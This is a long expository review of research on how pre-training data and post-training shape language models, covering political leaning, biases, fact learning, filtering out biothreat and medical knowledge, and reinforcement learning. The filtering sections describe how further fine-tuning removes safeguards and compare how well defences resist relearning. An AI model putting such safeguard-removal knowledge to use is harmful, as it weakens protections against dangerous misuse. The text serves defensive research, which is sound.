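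The team then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and its four left- and right-wing versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy on one of the two hate speech datasets was almost the same for all five, at 88.3% to 88.8%. On misinformation it ranged from 86.0% for the right-wing Reddit version to 88.8% for the original. The next table breaks down the hate speech scores by target.

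| Target of the hate speech | Left-wing news | Left-wing Reddit | Right-wing news | Right-wing Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The left-wing versions were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-wing versions were slightly better at detecting hate speech against white people. On misinformation, Feng and colleagues found that left-wing versions were stricter with right-wing outlets and more lenient with CNN and the New York Times, while right-wing versions did the opposite.

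These differences are small and don't all fit the pattern. For example, the right-wing Reddit version was the worst at detecting hate speech against men. Some of the scores for individual news outlets also seem to depend on very few test items. One version scored 96.3% for *National Review*, which is what 26 right answers out of 27 would give.

Still, the design is good because the versions had the same starting model, fine-tuning data and settings, which makes the partisan text the most likely cause of any consistent difference between them. Some of that text's influence survived fine-tuning on at least 77,000 examples of hateful and harmless text. But the models were fine-tuned as hate speech classifiers, not assistants, so nothing in their fine-tuning taught them how to discuss politics with a user.

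### How much a questionnaire can measure

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten chat models the same political test. When the prompt listed the four possible answers but did not require the model to choose one, Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never chose. A version of Mistral chose most often, but still gave a valid answer only 76% of the time. In a sample of the invalid answers, 63% contained arguments for both sides. In ten of the 12 earlier studies that Röttger's team reviewed, researchers avoided this problem by instructing the model to choose. But if a model would normally decline to take a side, a forced choice is poor evidence of what users will see.

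Small changes in wording also affect the results. Röttger's team varied only the opening question, for example by asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of how it "perceives" a statement. These changes moved GPT-3.5 by about three points on the compass, further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements. RoBERTa's shift of six points is well outside this range, but Feng's average shifts are well inside it. The comparison is rough, because the models and answer formats differ, and Feng's team found their own models moderately stable under rewording.

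The direction of a leaning is more reliable than its size. Röttger and colleagues tested how rewording affected two models, and both stayed on the liberal left throughout. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test partly by citing earlier work in which models leaned the same way on different questionnaires. The fixed format also makes it practical to compare large numbers of models. These are reasonable grounds for using the test to compare versions of one model, but they don't show how often the leaning affects an ordinary conversation.

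### Left-leaning text at every stage

Ceron's team looked for the source of the leaning in the training data of three models whose corpora don't overlap. They sampled documents from each corpus, excluding the code and mathematics sections, and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Model | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
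| The Pile | Pythia-12B | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2-11B | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| Dolma 3 (pre-training) | Olmo 3 7B | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (mid-training) | Olmo 3 7B | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.7 |
| SFT data | Olmo 3 7B | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| DPO data | Olmo 3 7B | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

Post-training data contains less political content than the pre-training corpora, but that content leans further left. The true left-to-right ratios could be higher, because the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents when the team tested it on news articles.

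The researchers then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. For each issue, they calculated the stance of the data as

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

where $S$ is the number of documents in favour and $O$ the number against. They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement to average out the effects of wording. The correlation between data and model was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and its main pre-training corpus, and 0.96 for the SFT version and its SFT data. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished one, though less consistently.

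These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is calculated from only eight points, and the four pre-training corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Olmo's opinions would therefore probably match Falcon's corpus nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation. To do so, they would need a model trained on a corpus with clearly different politics.

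### Base models near the centre, chat models on the left

Other researchers have concluded that the leaning comes mainly from post-training. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked base and chat versions of the same models policy questions from a survey of American voters. On their scale for the 2022 survey, people who call themselves strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 scored near the centre, and the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored −1.7. All three chat versions scored around −2.75. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports the same pattern with a different test and three open model families.

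But guessing also pulls a score towards the centre, as it may have done in the misalignment test Tice's team used. A base model with a real leaning of −2.75 that guesses half the time would score about −1.4. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) raises this possibility, noting that base models often write incoherent text or fail to follow instructions. Aldahoul and colleagues had to exclude a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because for every policy it picked whichever option came first, "Support" or "Oppose". The other three mostly gave the same answers in either order, so random guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

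A base model could also score near the centre because it has learned to continue text by both left-wing and right-wing authors. Aldahoul's team found that the base models they tested gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the chat versions were about as consistent as strongly partisan voters. One possible explanation is that a model learns both sets of opinions from the corpus and post-training makes one dominant, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

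The choice of SFT data can change which opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and responses. They asked open-ended questions, so the models could stay neutral, and had GPT-4o classify the answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers from a small Llama 3 model by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised support for immigration by 15 points. WildChat's responses came from GPT-3.5, which often avoids taking sides, so the fine-tuned model may have learned to do the same.

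Preference learning after SFT usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the standard preference data, in which the better and worse responses tend to express similar values. With pairs they built to differ in values, preference learning could change the model's stance. Even with the standard data, one method raised support for climate action by 27 points.

### Swapping the instruction data

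Bhatia's experiment varied the SFT data but did not measure how much the base model matters by comparison. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured this for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. One is anchoring, where a mention of 74% in the question pulls the answer towards 74%. The team gave each model pairs of prompts with and without the misleading element, and turned the difference between its answers into a score from −1 to 1, which is positive if the model showed the expected bias and negative if it erred in the opposite direction.

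One study used two base models whose developers had already fine-tuned them on instruction datasets, OLMo-7B on Tulu-2 and T5-11B on Flan. The researchers first repeated this fine-tuning with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They then swapped the datasets, again using three seeds, so that OLMo learned from Flan and T5 from Tulu-2. Biases should be most similar among models with the same base if they come from pre-training, and among models with the same instruction data if they come from that data.

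An individual bias score from a single fine-tuning run is not very reliable. Some scores were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Averages over three seeds were more stable, but they correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

The next table shows why the swap was necessary. It gives scores for two biases, overvaluing a guaranteed outcome and judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, before and after the developers' original fine-tuning.

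| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for certainty | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Believability, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Believability, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The base model largely determined the direction of a bias that only became visible after fine-tuning, although from this table alone, fine-tuning seems to have created most of the biases. After the swap, most OLMo-based models still had negative scores in the first two rows, and most T5-based models still had positive ones. The same could be true of politics, so a base model near the political centre doesn't prove that its chat version got its leaning from the post-training data. A swap like this one would be a better test.

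Across all 32 biases, models with different bases were on average 12% further apart than models with the same base. Models tuned on different instruction data were only 4% further apart than models tuned on the same data. The base model mattered more, but the groups overlapped a lot. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

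That replication is important because the main experiment may have understated the influence of fine-tuning. To save computing, the team trained a relatively small set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the pre-training text, because OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and training method too, and any of these could produce different biases.

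Christian and colleagues found that the base model similarly influenced values when they trained reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical preference data. They also compared the developers' own chat models, up to Llama's 70-billion-parameter version. In all 21 pairings, Llama gave relatively more probability to "Freedom" as the greatest thing ever and Gemma to "Love". The gap generally grew with model size, so larger models are not converging on the same values, though each developer's own post-training could explain some of the gap.

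### When preference learning makes a model agree

Fine-tuning can also make a bias much worse. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B with SFT and then either PPO or DPO, using about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They tested the models before and after each stage.

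The largest change was in the models' rate of agreement with 1,152 stereotyped statements about demographic groups, which rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during SFT. Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by an average of 25%, also mostly during SFT. Leaks of private information rose by 12%, mainly during PPO or DPO. Toxicity hardly changed. The models got better at recognising immoral acts, missing about 39% of them instead of 57%.

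Li's team suspects that training on helpful responses made the models more inclined to agree with users. This could also explain results other than those on stereotypes. Every act in the ethics test was wrong, so a model that answers "yes" more often when asked whether something is immoral will score higher without understanding ethics any better. In the privacy test, the user tells the model a secret, asks it to keep the secret and then asks for it back. A higher leak rate there reflects compliance with the latest request and has nothing to do with personal data in the corpus.

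The stereotype test has no statements that an unbiased model should agree with, and it counts "uncertain" as unbiased. Some of the increase may therefore come from fine-tuned models giving clear answers where base models didn't. The experiment shows convincingly that ordinary preference data can make a model endorse stereotypes when a user suggests them. It doesn't show that the model learned new stereotypes from that data, since it could easily have learned them in pre-training.

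### Less like people

If pre-training teaches a model to predict what people write, a base model might also be good at predicting what people do, including their mistakes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this with transcripts of psychology experiments on 208,000 participants. They measured the probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses, which is the pre-training loss applied to human choices.

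Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. These gaps are small but growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models got better at predicting people with each generation.

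Post-trained models tend to be more certain of their answers, which would hurt their predictions of people, who are inconsistent. Binz and colleagues found that the models' most likely answer also matched people's choices less often than before post-training, which greater certainty alone would not cause. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. In reasoning, post-training rewards the correct answer, while people often use a shortcut and get it wrong.

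Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted behaviour in new experiments 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model did.

Binz's finding is compatible with Itzhak's, because Itzhak's method groups models by their differences, so it can miss a change that all the models share. If two base models score 0.6 and 0.2 on some bias and fine-tuning lowers both scores by 0.1, the scores are still 0.4 apart, although both models are less biased.

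## Can fine-tuning add or remove knowledge?

Facts are a clearer test of fine-tuning than opinions, because an answer about someone's birthplace is either right or wrong. A popular view is that fine-tuning adds very few facts. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

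### How far a thousand examples go

To test the hypothesis, Zhou's team fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Three-quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in the style of a helpful assistant. They used no preference learning. Crowd workers compared responses to 300 test prompts and judged the model's at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned to human preferences, in 65%.

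A few good examples can turn a strong base model into a decent assistant. But most of the prompts used to test this were open-ended, and a pleasant style can hide wrong answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred those from the LIMA copy 84% of the time. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 fine-tuning examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands.

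That rules out the claim that a handful of examples is enough for any task. It doesn't show where the extra skill came from, since more examples might only help a model use abilities it already has. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, therefore measured how much information it takes to adapt a model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

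This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches score $\delta$ on task $T$ when it can use a model with parameters $\theta$. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or changes to the parameters. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model solved 72% of the school mathematics problems with the help of a program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes. Without such a program, the base models in the study solved between 3% and 30%. Very little mathematics fits into 545 bytes, so nearly all the necessary information must already have been in the model. Reaching the best possible score took a much larger program. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept improving until the program reached about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself.

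The evidence therefore supports the hypothesis's claim that most of a model's information comes from pre-training, but not the claim that fine-tuning is quick or only cosmetic. The hypothesis also assumes that fine-tuning can bring out anything a model has memorised, which is not always true.

### Memorised but out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so the models couldn't have learned the answers anywhere else. Each biography had six sentences, always in the same order. Anya Briar Forger's, for example, gives her date of birth, then her birthplace (Princeton), university (MIT), subject (communications), employer (Meta) and place of work (Menlo Park). They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as which company someone worked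 for, and tested them on the other half.

The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text up to a fact, they predicted its first token more than 99% of the time. But after fine-tuning, they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. A model with 682 million parameters failed too, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

This is because, in the training text, Anya's employer always came after her name, date of birth, birthplace, university and subject. The model could predict "Meta" from any combination of these that identified her, and minimising the loss did not require it to rely on her name. But a question about her employer gives only her name. Her date of birth, by contrast, always came straight after her name, and accuracy on dates of birth was 33%.

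Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by using probes to test whether each fact could be read from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. Just after the person's name, a probe identified the employer about 2% of the time, which is close to chance. It succeeded nearly every time only at the last token before the employer's name.

Changing the pre-training text solved the problem, with the same fine-tuning:

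| Pre-training text for each person | Correct answers about new people |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

When the order varies, Anya's employer sometimes comes first, with only her name before it, so the model has to link the two directly. A probe could then identify all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared. Including varied biographies of some people also made it easier to retrieve facts about people who had only one biography.

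Mixing questions about half of the people into pre-training also raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, with a single biography per person. Developers now do something similar when they include instructions and responses in mid-training, as with Olmo 3.

Real corpora are rarely as uniform as these biographies. The web describes a famous person in thousands of ways, so this problem probably mainly affects facts that appear on only one or two pages. For those facts, having a language model reword the page before pre-training may help more than any amount of fine-tuning afterwards.

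### New facts can damage old ones

Fine-tuning can also introduce facts that were never in the corpus. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied how this affects the facts a model already has. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model each factual question many times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

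The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer with the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did little harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and its other answers had got worse. When half of the training facts were unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8%. When all of them were unknown, accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

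Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented most of this. The model then declined to answer about 40% of the test questions and got 61.8% of the rest right, however long the training lasted.

Gekhman's team also found that fine-tuning worked best on facts the base model got right only some of the time. Training on these gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts the model always got right. Both sets taught the same format, so fine-tuning must also have changed how well the model could use what it had learned in pre-training.

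### Why learning about Bergadena affects Milan

Gekhman's experiments used a single model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues later found the same damage in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training set contained only known facts.

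Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. An experiment by Kaplan's team suggests that this happens because new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught a model which country each of up to a million invented places was in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model learned both kinds completely, but a million realistic names cut its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while codes cut it by at most four at any scale. A common explanation for the lost accuracy is that training on answers a model doesn't know teaches it to guess, and another is that the model runs out of room to store facts. Either should have caused similar damage with names and codes, so interference fits the results much better.

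The researchers explain this with a simple model of memory, in which a fact links a key $k$ (the network's representation of the subject) to a direction $u$ (the answer). Learning a new fact with key $k_{\text{new}}$ and answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

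Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average direction of the answers the model currently predicts. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, and raises it more when the two keys are more similar. A random code's key is less similar to Milan's, so learning a fact about the code is less likely to change the model's answer for Milan.

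To vary the similarity, the team replaced parts of the invented names with pieces of code. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine similarity to real cities before fine-tuning.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces of code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
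| Names with one piece of code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Gekhman's team found that learning unknown facts also harmed answers to types of question that were not in the training set. Interference between place names doesn't obviously explain this, and Kaplan's experiment with invented places covered only one type of question. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts, which could cause the wider harm.

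The damage is largely avoidable, whatever its full cause. Kaplan's team briefly trained the model on facts it already knew and saved a copy. They then trained the model on the new facts, with a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. This penalty is similar to the KL penalty in preference learning. Accuracy on known facts fell by about two points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

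### Learning a fact and using it

A fine-tuned model may be able to repeat a new fact without being able to reason with it. Raghavendra's team collected 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ended, and fine-tuned the model on a direct question about each, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They then asked it questions that needed a second step, such as who that artist's father is.

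| Two-step questions answered correctly | Base model | Model first trained to reason in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the events | 12% | 27% |
| After fine-tuning on the events | 37% | 55% |
| With the event in the prompt instead | 34% | 71% |

Fine-tuning added usable knowledge, but for the model that had learned to reason in steps, describing the event in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning. The three-point difference for the base model is too small to mean much on a test of only 100 questions.

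### Leaving a subject out of the corpus

Removing knowledge after pre-training is harder than adding it, because training that stops a model from using its knowledge tends to leave that knowledge in place, as DPO did with GPT-2's toxic text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that further fine-tuning can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. O'Brien's team therefore tried to prevent a model from learning about biological threats in the first place.

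The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some on the full corpus and some on filtered versions. To build the filters, they used a language model to list technical terms from papers on the subject. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents and 9% of those in mid-training. A less strict version passed the flagged mid-training documents to a classifier, which rejected only about half of them. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, but the text was less varied.

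The test questions covered relatively harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Many were easy to guess, and always picking the longest of the four options scored 46%. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each option separately, so the model couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and they had no apparent loss of general ability outside biology.

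The team then trained the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this relearning better than models with the best existing post-training safeguards, and for more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards had lasted. The team also tested training on ordinary Wikipedia text about unrelated subjects. This quickly restored the knowledge in models that relied on circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the forbidden subject. It did not change the filtered models' scores, because unrelated text can't supply facts that a model never learned.

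Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models had trained on, and someone who can train for that long could probably train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good text would be harder, since the original dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They also tried adding false documents about the subject to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

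The results from O'Brien's team seem to conflict with the finding that toxic text in the corpus can make a model easier to detoxify. The team suggests that the results differ because theirs concern knowledge, while toxicity is a tendency. A model can be abusive without precise information, but it can learn a specific technical fact only from the few documents that contain it. This explanation is plausible, though no single experiment has compared filtering toxic text with filtering technical information.

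### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering can also miss knowledge in documents about something else. GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted on English pages. Alec Radford, the lead researcher on GPT-2, later worked on a filter for such fragments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). The paper used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping general biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in a corpus of educational web pages. In one version, those tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

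The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and compared their loss on medical text with that of unfiltered models. At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

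Larger filtered models, however, relearned more easily. As a proportion of their original training, they needed less medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model. They still resisted relearning better than models treated with RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge after pre-training. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much text to catch up as the RMU model did.

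Document filtering did much worse on this measure, needing only 1.5 times as much text as RMU. O'Brien's team found that it had a far bigger advantage over post-training methods. The two studies used different measures and safeguards, but the difference in subject may also help explain the gap. Medical remarks appear on many kinds of web pages, while detailed text on biological threats is rarer and more concentrated. O'Brien's team tested only one model size, so there is no direct evidence of how their results would change in larger models.

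### What filtered models can still do

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. This seriously limits filtering as a defence now that models routinely search the web, although a person could often find the same page without the model's help. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a prompt containing the relevant information. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could use the same weakness to let the model draw on a separate database of sensitive material for trusted users.

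A filter also can't remove information that a model can infer from the remaining data, as in the experiment with invented drugs. Real filters involve the same trade-off between safety and legitimate knowledge, since a doctor and an attacker may need some of the same facts.

Missing knowledge doesn't make a model decline to answer, either. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models generated the false statement that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The researchers therefore trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

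Rathi and Radford suspect that a model trained with placeholders learns to refuse by separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That would make it hard to get the model to answer some medical questions and refuse others. In a further test, probes on the filtered models were poor at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease.

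## Does pre-training data limit what reinforcement learning can teach?

A developer can fine-tune a model on a fact it has never seen, because the training example contains the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write a correct solution itself before training can make that solution more likely. The pre-training corpus largely determines what a model can write, so it could limit reinforcement learning more than it limits other fine-tuning.

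### Rewarding answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, a program can score the model's answers, as was done for Olmo 3. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits large-scale training of this kind with most of the progress behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

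A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Each update raises or lowers the probability of an answer's tokens in proportion to its advantage, up to a limit. The program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

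### One chance in a million

As with Olmo 3, a group is useful only if its answers get different rewards. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$.

| Chance of a correct answer | Groups that teach something |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| One in a million | 0.0008% |

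In the last row, only one group in 125,000 is useful. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts. If all of them had been this hard, one pass with eight answers per prompt would have produced 0.84 correct answers on average. At 10,000 tokens per answer, getting one correct answer would take about 10 billion tokens, more than a fifth of the tokens in Olmo 3's SFT dataset.

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, and only about 0.00002 bits on average when the model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly. Pre-training, by contrast, corrects the model at every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts how much a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

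But the odds can change during training. Suppose a solution takes six steps and the model gets each step right 10% of the time, so it completes the whole solution one time in a million. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 50%, the chance of a complete solution becomes 1.6%, and about 12% of groups will contain one. A low starting probability therefore limits learning much more when the model lacks the individual steps than when it only fails to combine them. The partial rewards in Clay's *Forrest Gump* experiment helped in a similar way.

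### Settling on the style of one source

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) controlled the whole pre-training corpus, which most researchers who study reinforcement learning can't do. They pre-trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical documents, code and different combinations of three sets of worked problems.

| Dataset | Problems | Form of the solutions | Model that wrote them |
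|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags | Mixtral-8x7B |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary prose | Llama 3.1 405B |

The formats are easy to tell apart, so the team could see which source a model was imitating in each answer. They then trained the models with PPO on questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a reward of 1 or 0.

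A 150-million-parameter model pre-trained on all three datasets switched to writing nearly all its answers as TinyGSM functions in less than one pass through the questions. The switch coincided with the largest rise in accuracy. The model's answers also became less varied, and by the end of training, the share of test problems it could solve at least once in 64 tries had fallen slightly.

Reinforcement learning usually moved the model to the format in which the base model was most accurate, but not always. One base model, trained on TinyGSM and four passes through OpenMathInstruct1, wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's. Reinforcement learning moved it to the TinyGSM format. Increasing this to eight passes left the base model with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but reinforcement learning then moved it to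 the OpenMathInstruct1 format. This model finished with lower accuracy and got worse towards the end of training. The same thing happened with GRPO.

The format a model settled on also depended on its size. The billion-parameter model pre-trained on all three datasets settled on prose, although it used prose least often at the start and was more accurate with TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to reach correct answers in words, while a small one depends on simple code.

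They also tested the billion-parameter models on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, after reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions alone.

| Worked problems in the corpus | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 (four passes) | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% |

Adding OpenMathInstruct2 to a pre-training corpus that contained TinyGSM raised the MATH-500 score by nearly 29 points before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then added between 4 and 10 points, with larger gains for models that started higher. Some of this improvement comes from practice on similar problems, since OpenMathInstruct2 contains many problems generated from the training questions that accompany MATH-500.

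When GPT-4.5 classified the mistakes that the models had stopped making, most were misread questions or faulty logic, so the improvement wasn't only in format. Training on easy problems therefore improved performance on harder ones, as the six-step example would predict. But single-try accuracy barely changed on recent problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

These models are tiny and were trained on unusually uniform text, while a web corpus contains far more than three styles of solution. A stronger KL penalty also preserved some of the prose answers with little loss of accuracy. But comparisons between published models can't replace this experiment, because the researchers used the same fine-tuning and knew exactly what had changed in the corpus.

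### Checking and backtracking

Reinforcement learning may work better on models that already have certain reasoning habits. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave a Qwen model and a Llama model of the same size identical reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. Qwen improved a great deal, while Llama stalled. Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen habitually checked its work and backtracked from dead ends, which Llama rarely did.

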